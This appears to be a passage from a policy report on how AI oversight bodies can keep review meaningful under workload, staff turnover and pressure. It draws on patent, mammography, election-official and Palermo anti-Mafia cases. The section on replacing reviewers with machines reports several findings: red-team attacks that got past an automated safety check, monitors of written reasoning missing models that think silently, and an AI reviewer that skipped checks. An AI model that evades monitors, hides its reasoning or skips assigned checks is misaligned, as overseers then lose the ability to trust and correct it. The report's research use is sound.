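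*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It predicts this where reviewers or their organisations take the blame for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more material. An AI oversight body usually can't change the first two conditions, but it may be able to limit what developers submit.

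Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against an AI's errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Experts may also lose their skill if they only check a machine's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, recommends that experts regularly do the task without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

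### Approval by habit

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

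That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones, but they do seem to read them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks without knowing what the study measured. At some point in each session, one harmless request changed into a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

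Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects may well be more careful. But even if they were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

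### Patent examiners with less time

US patent examiners provide some of the best evidence on what experts do when they get less time for each case. The Patent Office sets the hours per application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10–15%. In artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours per application and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4.

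Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results do not simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted faster. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not get better inventions to judge.

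Examiners granted a larger share of applications with each promotion. The grant rate at GS-14 was 10 to 19 percentage points higher than at GS-7, depending on how the analysis separated promotion from years of experience. That is a large difference relative to the sample's overall grant rate of 68%.

The timing also suggests that lack of time was the cause. The grant rate jumped when an examiner was promoted and eventually fell again if she stayed in the same grade, perhaps because she learned to find grounds for rejection more quickly. If examiners just became more lenient with age or higher pay, the rate should have kept rising between promotions.

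Time pressure pushes patent examiners towards approval because the law presumes that an application is valid. Examiners must find and write down reasons to reject an application, but need to give almost none to grant it. The most time-consuming ground for rejection is that the invention would have been obvious to a specialist who knew the earlier work. After promotions, examiners based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness and contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted.

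The extra patents appear to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman checked how the same applicants fared in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those granted at GS-7. On average, 44% succeeded at both. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that success abroad is an imperfect measure of quality, but a lower average success rate implies that the additional patents were worse than the rest.

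Reduced supervision might instead explain the rise in the grant rate, because the last two promotions let examiners sign some or all decisions alone. But the rate also rose at earlier promotions, which do not formally change supervision, though supervisors may have informally checked the work less closely.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant 40,000–45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. But applicants would wait longer unless the office hired more examiners.

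### Mammogram readers who did not tire

A very large trial in the English breast screening service tested a way to offset readers' tiredness and found no benefit. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35. If both start at the same end of a batch and lose concentration as they go, they will be at their worst for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had a computer randomly assign the second reader to work in the same order as the first or the opposite order.

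The trial covered 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the gain from opposite orders is 4 more cancers found per 10,000 women.

There seems to have been no loss of concentration to correct, since individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the same data, covering up to 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. Detection did not fall over the 200 cases. The share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

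Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this was partly because the readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks. They cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time only when images arrived quickly. But control over the pace may not always be enough. In Norway's screening programme, the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

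*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Serious discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations linked more serious discrepancies to longer shifts and higher workloads.

Together, the patent and mammography studies imply that an oversight body should protect the time available for each item and let reviewers control their pace before it turns to fixed breaks or the order in which items are read. The studies also imply that faster work is not necessarily worse. By the end, the mammogram readers spent a quarter less time per case and missed no more cancers, whereas someone else had cut the patent examiners' hours. An office therefore has to measure what its reviewers miss as well as how fast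 they work.

Examining a patent application takes days of legal and technical judgment, while reading a mammogram takes about a minute. Investigating whether a model deceived its testers is more like examining a patent application, and sorting a thousand short answers into safe and unsafe is more like reading mammograms.

### Fifty hours for a thousand items

Suppose the example office receives 1,000 AI outputs a week, of which 20 are seriously faulty. Reading all 1,000 at 6 minutes each takes 100 hours, but the evaluators have only 50. The table compares their options, assuming that a 6-minute reading detects 90% of faults, a 3-minute reading detects 70%, and an automated filter can select 500 outputs that together contain 80% of the faults. All three rates are invented.

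| Method | Hours | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at 6 minutes | 100 | 18 | 2 |
| Read everything at 3 minutes | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| Read a random half at 6 minutes | 50 | 9 | 11 |
| Read the half chosen by the filter at 6 minutes | 50 | 14.4 | 5.6 |

Halving the review hours roughly triples the number of missed faults, even with the better methods. Filtering is only slightly better than skimming everything, and that ranking depends on the assumptions. Skimming would be better if the half selected by the filter contained less than 78% of the faults. If skimming detected less than 45% of the faults, even reading a random half carefully would be better.

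Reading a random half of the items misses the most faults, but it gives a fair picture of the unread items. With the filter, the office can get a similar picture by also reading 50 random items a week from the rejected half. This takes 5 more hours a week and would find about 19 faults a year. If the filter got worse and the half it selected contained only 60% of the faults, the sample would find about 37 a year.

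### Caps, test items, rotation and refusal

A cap limits how many items each evaluator has to review. If ten evaluators each review for two hours a day, they have 100 hours a week, enough for 1,000 items at 6 minutes each. If two of them fall ill, the cap should drop to 800. Without a cap, the other eight would probably try to read all 1,000, at 4.8 minutes each. A limit on hours alone would not prevent this, because people can stay within their hours by skimming. The patent study also suggests that an office shouldn't automatically give senior staff less time per item, even though they may work faster.

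A cap achieves little unless the office can refuse the surplus or label it "not reviewed". Otherwise the surplus becomes a backlog that managers will be under pressure to clear. The US Patent Office has described cutting its waiting times and backlog as its biggest challenge. Frakes and Wasserman point out that delays are easier to see and measure than the quality of a review. An AI office would similarly be tempted to rush reviews when a developer's model is ready for release, so it should agree on a weekly limit before the first submission arrives. If the law requires it to review everything, it can at least publish how many items got less than the planned time.

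The office can also make submissions easier to check. It could require developers to explain what each item is for, what they have already tested and where they are unsure. Evaluators would then spend less time reconstructing this information, a task programmers complain about. Having to write explanations may also lead developers to submit less.

Planted test items are known faults that the office secretly mixes into ordinary work to see how many its evaluators catch. Airport security does this routinely with simulated weapons. In one undercover test, screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

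Twenty planted items a week would take the example office about two hours. After five weeks it would have 100 results, enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 70%. But if ten evaluators share the items, each sees only ten, too few to judge anyone individually, so the office should use the results to adjust the workload, not to discipline people. It also needs to vary the planted faults, because evaluators may learn to recognise them. The planted items need to be removed before anyone acts on the reviews.

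Rotation between tasks has less support as a way to keep people alert. One study found no difference in how many simulated threats baggage screeners detected in the usual 20-minute sessions and in sessions of up to 60 minutes that they could end when they liked. The mammogram readers raised more false alarms after a break, so frequent forced changes could do harm. Rotation makes more sense when a machine sets the pace of work, or to let evaluators practise testing models without AI help. The reasons for rotating who reviews disturbing material are different.

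Of these measures, a cap with a right of refusal most directly addresses the problem in the patent study, though nobody has tested one on people who review AI. Planted items let the office check whether its cap is low enough, but they don't reduce anyone's workload. A filter is useful when the office cannot refuse work, as long as someone keeps checking what the filter rejects.

### Replacing reviewers with machines

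People get tired, resign and give in to threats, so it seems reasonable to let machines do the reviewing. Anthropic's experiment provides good evidence for this. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053).

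A machine also has no home address, savings or career to threaten, so in the model of threats described earlier, no threat could make it give in. An office should usually accept this argument when the items are numerous, similar and quick to judge, because a reviewer who approves almost all of them adds little except a false sense of safety.

But someone still has to act on the alarm. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If a monitor reports that a new model may be deceiving its testers, a person has to decide whether to delay the release, and the developer can pressure that person. Alarms can also overload reviewers. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of 50,000 items a week produces 1,000 false alarms, as many items as the example office was already struggling to read. Someone also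 has to set the monitor's sensitivity, and a developer could gain more by influencing that choice than by threatening any single reviewer.

AI reviewers do not get tired, but they may still skip checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed financial figures in AI-written drafts. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the errors it missed were ones it had not looked for. An office can tell an AI reviewer to check everything, but should inspect its records to confirm that it did.

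AI reviewers may also share blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. The points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer raised. One AI reviewer working beside a person is therefore useful, but a panel of only AI reviewers would probably miss things that people notice.

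People can't intimidate an automated check, but they can trick it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's automated check, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were much more malicious than ordinary use, so 7% is not a normal error rate, but an oversight body has to expect some deliberate attempts.

Automated review is least dependable on the hardest question, whether an advanced model is hiding something. Many monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a model's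 internal activity directly, and Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them.

Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes that Claude makes to the systems a business runs on. An oversight body could divide its work similarly, with machines checking routine items and people deciding a small number of important questions. In the same 50 hours a week, the example office's evaluators could spend half an hour on each of the 100 most important items.

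## Keeping enough experienced staff

The questions still left to people usually require the most experience, so an oversight body needs to know how fast its staff leave, why, and how much work it loses with each departure.

### How fast US election officials leave

Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) tracked turnover over an unusually long period in a job that attracts public hostility. For *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, they compiled the names of 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions. They counted a change when a jurisdiction had a different chief election official than four years earlier.

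By this measure, turnover rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022. It reached 41% in 2024, the highest rate in at least 25 years (Parks, 2025, *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*).

These are four-year rates. If the same share of officials left every year, 28% would be about 8% a year, and 41% about 12%. The true number of departures is somewhat higher, because a post that changed hands three times in four years counts only once.

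Comparing turnover over periods of different lengths can make one place look worse than another. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of election officials, found that half the counties in 11 Western states had changed their chief election official since November 2020, a period of five years. At the national pace of 41% over four years, one would expect 48% over five, so turnover in those states is close to the national average.

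### Threats, age, workload and pay

Turnover began rising 16 years before the 2020 election, so threats after that election cannot explain the rise. Between 2004 and 2020, the four-year turnover rate grew by an average of 1.6 percentage points every four years. On that trend, Ferrer and colleagues would have expected a rate of about 35% in 2022, 4 points below the actual figure. Even if hostility caused that whole gap, it would account for only about a tenth of the turnover between 2018 and 2022. The pandemic may also have caused some of the turnover in that period.

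Threats look more important in large jurisdictions, those with at least 100,000 voting-age residents. Turnover there stayed at around 35% from 2004 to 2020, then jumped to 46% in 2022. In a 2022 survey, 67% of officials serving more than 250,000 residents said they had experienced harassment, compared with 20% of those serving fewer than 25,000.

Issue One similarly found that 80% of Western counties where the 2020 presidential vote was close lost a chief election official, compared with 40% of those where one candidate won by more than 50 points. But populous counties also had higher turnover, and the comparison does not separate the effect of a close vote from the effect of population.

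Ferrer and colleagues also tested the link more directly by matching their turnover records to a 2023 survey of officials. Turnover was about the same in places with more reported harassment as in places with less. This is only weak evidence against threats as the main cause, because the survey covered whoever held the post in 2023, and a newcomer may not know what her predecessor went through. Ferrer and colleagues say the survey was not designed to answer this question.

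Retirement probably explains part of the long rise in turnover. About 63% of officials were 50 or older in surveys from 2004 to 2008, and 74% were in 2020. Of those aged 65 or over in 2020, 62% had left by early 2024, compared with 36% of those between 50 and 65. At these rates, if the share of officials aged 65 or over grew by 10 points and the share between 50 and 65 fell by the same amount, turnover would rise by about 2.6 points. That is about a quarter of the 11-point rise between 2004 and 2022.

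The job has also become harder. A 2002 federal law required statewide computerised voter lists and accessible voting machines, and many officials said it increased their workload. Turnover rose between 2004 and 2006, soon after the law took effect. Officials have since had to learn cybersecurity, though a third of jurisdictions have no full-time election staff. Ferrer and colleagues also blame low pay, but they do not compare turnover in better-paid and worse-paid offices.

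People often leave for several reasons at once. Cathy Darling Allen ran elections in Shasta County, California, for almost 20 years and retired in May 2024 with heart failure. She wrote that she needed to reduce stress, which was difficult in her job in the current environment. Her departure could be classified under age, health, workload or hostility. Issue One classes 76% of the Western departures as voluntary, but that category includes departures like hers.

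Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons. The county's supervisors then appointed a man who, according to Issue One, had embraced fringe theories associated with election denial. A vacancy gives whoever appoints the replacement a chance to change how the office does its job without dismissing anyone.

The election data suggest that better security will help an AI oversight body keep some people, but that most departures will have other causes. The body should ask departing staff about workload, pay and health as well as threats, preferably through someone who does not write their references.

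### Staffing at public AI bodies in late 2026

The main US government office for testing advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

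ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the centre, includes a share of a government loan and estimates about $15 million for 2026. It also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the full $15 million would pay for only about 43 such employees. IFP thinks $26 million would pay for a minimal version of the centre and $84 million for everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027.

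The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has since been acting director on top of his main job.

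In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. If the three officials stopped supervising the centre's tests, it would be a noticeable loss to such a small office.

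ABC News's report that the centre has stopped publishing its research seems too strong, since NIST lists a draft guide from the centre that is open for public comment until February 2027. But Congress complained more specifically that the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

In February 2025, the Trump administration planned mass dismissals of probationary employees, who have weak job protection. Axios (2025) pointed out that most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Fortune (2025) cited reports of plans to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to Lawfare, the plans also put at risk a federal drive that had recruited 250 AI specialists by October 2024.

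Other US agencies with AI duties have also lost people, and a government can need more than a year to refill posts it cut in weeks. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, cut its workforce in 2025 and spent much of 2026 trying to rebuild it. In September 2026 it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). About 250 of its prospective hires were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

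The White House has no large team for biological risks from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it has relied on a few temporary staff, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The White House says it remains committed to the subject and is strengthening a policy it inherited in poor condition.

The British and European bodies are larger. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Its *Current openings* page lists eight jobs, at least four of which are only invitations to express interest. So few openings might mean the institute is nearly full or cannot afford to hire. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff at its AI Office in 2024 and reported more than 125 in 2025. Those totals include lawyers, economists and administrators, so they don't show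 how many people can test a model.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

Companies can lose experienced overseers through reorganisations as well as resignations. OpenAI has changed its safety teams several times in just over two years. The table draws on TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

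| Date | Change | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a team for controlling future AI much smarter than people | Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closed | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months | Seven employees moved to other teams |
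| July 2026 | Safety and research merged under one leader | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left |
| Summer 2026 | The Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, lost its head | Dylan Scandinaro moved to other work at OpenAI |

The last change led to a public dispute. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and now says the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the role. TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

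In both accounts, senior people divide the work by subject. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. For oversight, it matters more whether one of them can stop a release and has been in the job long enough to know when to do it. Scandinaro had come from Anthropic in February and led the team for about five months.

There are good arguments for moving safety staff closer to the people who build models. A separate team may learn about a problem too late, or write warnings that nobody reads. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the move would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI could still act on a warning after the changes. In early August it slowed its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a critical threshold.

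The main argument against merging is that safety staff then report to someone whose main job is to produce better models. Frequent reorganisation also causes problems, even when nobody leaves the company. If seven people move to seven different teams, they keep their individual knowledge but no longer check one another's work, and an outside evaluator who used to call one of them has to find out whom to call.

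OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in October. These cases don't establish a turnover rate, which would require the total number of safety staff and the number who joined or left. Well-known people also attract more attention when they leave than when they stay. An AI company could show its turnover by publishing yearly figures for its safety staff, including how many have worked there for at least three years.

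### Whether turnover lowers performance

The economists Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) provide some of the best evidence that it can. They studied Brazilian towns, where a new mayor's party often replaces many municipal employees, including school staff. They compared towns where the governing party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Luck plays a large part in such close results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

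A change in the mayor's party led to more replacements among school staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control showed no such fall, so a general upheaval is unlikely to be the cause. The fall is small for a single pupil, but it affected whole school systems. The new staff may also have been political appointees, so the study does not isolate the effect of lost experience.

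Turnover can also harm the work of people who stay. Matthew Ronfeldt, Susanna Loeb and James Wyckoff (2013) examined more than 850,000 yearly records of pupils in New York City and found that pupils scored lower in English and mathematics when more of the teachers in their grade had changed. Differences in the quality of individual teachers did not seem to fully explain the lower scores. When people leave an evaluation office, the remaining staff have to train newcomers and take over unfinished cases.

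The election data are more reassuring. In a preliminary analysis, Ferrer and colleagues found no noticeable fall in voter participation where the chief official had changed. Participation is a crude measure, because most people will vote whether or not the official is new. But almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election ran well, despite the record turnover.

Election offices may cope because they rarely hire complete beginners. Parks reports that close to 60% of the replacements had already worked in elections and almost 80% in government. In large jurisdictions, recent chief officials had worked in the field for an average of 11 years before taking the post. AI evaluation has existed as a profession for only a few years, so an office that loses its chief evaluator will find far fewer people with that much experience.

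### The example office at two rates of departure

Suppose the example office loses 15% of its 24 evaluators a year, and each is equally likely to leave. After three years, about 15 of the original evaluators remain (24 × 0.85³). At 30% a year, about 8 remain. People with at least three years' experience at the office would fill about 60% of its posts at the lower rate and about a third at the higher rate.

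The office also loses working time when people leave. Suppose it takes six months to fill a post, and a new evaluator does half as much work as an experienced one in her first year. The office then loses half a year of work while the post is empty and another half-year while the newcomer learns. At 15% annual turnover, it has 3.6 departures a year and the output of 20.4 experienced evaluators. At 30%, it has 7.2 departures and the output of 16.8.

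The table starts from the 30% case and makes one improvement at a time.

| Change | Output, in experienced evaluators | Posts held for at least three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 8 |
| Fill posts in three months, not six | 18.6 | 8 |
| Newcomers do 70% of full work in their first year, not 50% | 18.2 | 8 |
| Departures fall to 20% a year | 19.2 | 12 |

Faster hiring and better training recover much of the lost output, but only fewer departures give the office more people who remember earlier cases.

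The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave is probably wrong. An office keeps more experience than this assumption implies if most leavers are newcomers who find the job doesn't suit them, and less if developers recruit its best-known evaluators. It should therefore record how long each leaver had worked there and which tests only that person knew how to run.

### What it costs to keep people

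Higher pay is the most obvious remedy and one of the most expensive. IFP uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary US civil service scale, in its cost estimates and says senior researchers will need more. The government already has special pay categories that allow higher salaries.

A 10% rise at that salary would cost the example office about $470,000 a year for its 24 evaluators. At IFP's cost of $350,000 per employee, each departure loses a year of work worth $350,000 but saves $175,000 in pay while the post is empty, a net loss of $175,000. The rise would therefore pay for itself if it prevented 2.7 departures a year. If turnover is 30%, it would have to fall to about 19%, which seems possible if pay is the main reason people leave. If turnover is 15%, it would have to fall to 4%, which is unlikely. These sums leave out recruitment costs and the value of experience, so they somewhat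 understate the benefit of a rise. A larger rise for the few people the office could not replace may be better still, though it can annoy their colleagues.

A month of overlap, in which a newcomer works beside the person she is replacing, costs about $29,000. Someone who gives a month's notice will be gone long before a successor arrives. An office can plan overlap for retirements and the ends of fixed contracts, but for other departures it has to hire before anyone gives notice. At 15% turnover, the example office has an average of 1.8 empty posts. If it could employ up to two more people than its official 24, it would usually have about 24 evaluators at work and spend roughly its planned budget. Many public bodies have a fixed limit on posts and would need permission to do this.

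Written case records are cheaper but can't preserve everything. Civic Roundtable (2026), which sells software to public bodies, argues that when people leave, election offices lose both knowledge of a procedure and knowledge of why it works as it does in a particular place. The company has an interest in selling a solution, but the distinction is useful. A good record of an AI test would include the settings, the result, the developer's explanation, and why the evaluator believed or doubted that explanation.

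If each of the 24 evaluators spent an hour a week on such records, the office would lose the equivalent of 0.6 of a full-time evaluator. If the records helped newcomers handle 70% of a full workload instead of 50%, the office would gain the equivalent of 1.4 evaluators at 30% turnover and 0.7 at 15%. Records are clearly worthwhile in an office that loses people quickly, but in a stable one they save only about as much time as they take. They also help colleagues who have to defend an old finding.

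Secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period, can fill a post quickly. IFP lists them among the short-term options for the US centre but calls such measures piecemeal. Someone who needs a year to learn the job will leave a one-year secondment just as she becomes fully useful. Secondments work better for people who are already trained, such as evaluators from another country's institute, or for a single test that needs a rare specialist. The White House's biological risk staff show what can happen when temporary staff replace a permanent team.

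A reserve of former staff would be useful in an emergency. At 30% turnover, more than 20 evaluators leave the example office in three years. If ten of them agreed to work three weeks a year, they would add only about two-thirds of a full-time evaluator's work. But if all ten came at once, after a serious incident or a wave of resignations, they would increase the office's output by more than half for those three weeks. They would need a yearly refresher and current security clearance. In the election data, only about 3.5% of new chief officials had held the same post before, which suggests that few former staff would return permanently.

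Of these measures, an office with high turnover should probably start with records and permission to hire in advance, because both are fairly cheap and help even if the office doesn't know why people leave. It should then spend money on whatever leavers say would have kept them. Higher pay may keep evaluators who can't afford to live near the office, but it will do little for those who are exhausted and need a lighter caseload. I would be wary of any plan that relies mostly on secondments.

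### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

An office that refused to hire people from AI developers would have less expertise, but one that hires them has to deal with their old loyalties, friendships and shares. This can apply even to an agency's director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration changed its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher in April 2026. That researcher appears to have been the director who lasted only days at the US centre that month.

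The usual solution is recusal, meaning an employee takes no part in cases involving a former employer. Suppose half of the example office's new evaluators come from developers and cannot work on cases involving those companies for two years. About six of the 24 would be restricted at any time with 30% turnover, and about three with 15%. The office could easily assign them other cases if they came from several companies, but if all six came from the same one, it would have trouble testing that company's models. Newcomers should also sell their shares in AI developers, because recusal from one company's cases does not remove an interest in how its competitors fare.

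Overseers' future jobs may be a bigger problem than their past ones. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Leniency seems to have been more common than strictness, which could in theory also impress a future employer. AI developers recruit heavily and pay well, so their overseers probably face a stronger temptation.

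A cooling-off period bars former staff from working for a company they oversaw for a set time after they leave. This gives staff less reason to do the company favours in hope of a job, because the job would come later and be less certain. It also makes the oversight role less attractive, particularly to young evaluators who may have few other employers to choose from. An office can partly offset this by paying people during the ban. Six months' pay at $195,200 a year is $97,600 per person, so a small office might limit the ban to staff who led a case against the company or had access to its competitors' secrets.

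An office should also require evaluators to report talks about a job with a developer as soon as the talks start, and should move them off that developer's cases the same day. The rule has to be easy to follow without embarrassment, or people will keep their plans secret until they resign.

Outside money for staff creates a similar conflict. IFP supports a bill that would set up a foundation through which companies and charities could help NIST, for example by paying for fellowships. This could bring in skilled people whom the centre cannot afford. But a developer that pays for a fellow who tests its models can decide not to pay for the next one. Donations for staff should therefore go into a common fund, and donors should have no say in whom the centre hires or what those people test.

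## Spreading decisions so that no one person is worth threatening

Lawyers, security and better pay make an overseer harder to influence, but they don't change what someone could gain by influencing her. Threatening her is worthwhile only if her decision settles the matter. A threat achieves much less if a colleague can finish the case, four other people also vote on it, or a rule already determines what happens next.

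Spreading decisions among several people matters most when a group has a very large amount to gain from threats. In the model of threats described earlier, none of the protections for a single official deterred a group with 1,000 to gain.

### Shared files and the Palermo pool

In the 1970s, Sicilian magistrates who investigated the Mafia usually worked alone, so killing one could end a case. Rocco Chinnici took over the investigating office at Palermo's court in 1979. The following year, according to Scaturro's *Once Upon a Time in Palermo* (2022), he founded a pool of investigating magistrates who shared what they learned. *E cadde sua eccellenza l'omertà* (2026) traces the idea to teams that had investigated terrorism. No special law supported the pool at first, as BlogSicilia points out, so other offices could copy it without waiting for legislation.

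The Mafia killed Chinnici in July 1983. Antonino Caponnetto took his place and formalized the pool. Its work led to the "maxi-trial", which opened in 1986 with about 475 defendants. Alternate judges sat through the hearings so that the trial could continue if someone killed a judge. In December 1987 the court convicted more than 300 defendants and sentenced 19 to life in prison. Italy's highest court upheld most of the convictions in January 1992.

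The pool protected the case better than it protected its members. In May 1992 a bomb killed Giovanni Falcone, the pool's best-known magistrate, and in July another killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino. The murders could not undo the verdicts, and they seem to have turned the state against the Mafia. The Independent calls them the great watershed in relations between the two, which had generally accommodated each other until then. Gian Carlo Caselli, a Turin judge who had helped design the pool, then asked for a transfer to Palermo and ran its prosecution office for seven years, according to a profile from the Università di Trieste. Sharing a case does not remove the motive for revenge, so the people who share it still need security.

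Antonino Meli's appointment did more damage to the pool than Chinnici's murder. When Caponnetto left, the council that governs Italy's judges passed over Falcone and chose Meli, who was more senior but had little experience of Mafia cases. Meli gave Mafia cases to magistrates outside the pool, which soon stopped working as a team. PAMI's *Le Istituzioni contro le mafie* covers the conflict between Meli and the pool. Seniority was a normal reason for such an appointment, so the council could have chosen him without anyone being corrupt or afraid. An oversight body can reduce the risk by writing shared casework into its rules, so that a new head cannot end it alone.

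Attackers can also strike a whole team at once. *Demanding Justice for the Justice System Itself* (Vieira, 2005) describes how Colombian paramilitaries, with the complicity of soldiers, killed 12 judicial officers in a single attack in 1989. Other judges in the region then asked to leave, and the official in charge told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that replacing them was the hard part. A team therefore needs a copy of its files, and people who could take over, in another location.

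The example office could share decisions by giving every case a second evaluator who knows enough to finish it. If a case takes 200 hours and the second evaluator spends 20 hours keeping up, this adds 10% to the work. It also raises the risk of leaks, since more people can see the developer's secrets. The office should tell developers about the arrangement, because it only deters people from making threats if they know a threat won't stop the case.

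### Panels and the price of a majority

Sharing files does not help if one person still makes the final decision. In the earlier example, a pressure group spent 12.5 on average to influence one official and succeeded half the time, so the smallest prize worth an attempt was 25. Suppose instead that five people vote on a release and three votes decide it. The members are independent, the group approaches all of them, and each is able to give in with probability 0.5. The expected cost is

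5 × 12.5 = 62.5

With five members, it is as likely that at least three give in as that at least three refuse, so the group again succeeds half the time. The prize therefore has to reach

62.5 / 0.5 = 125

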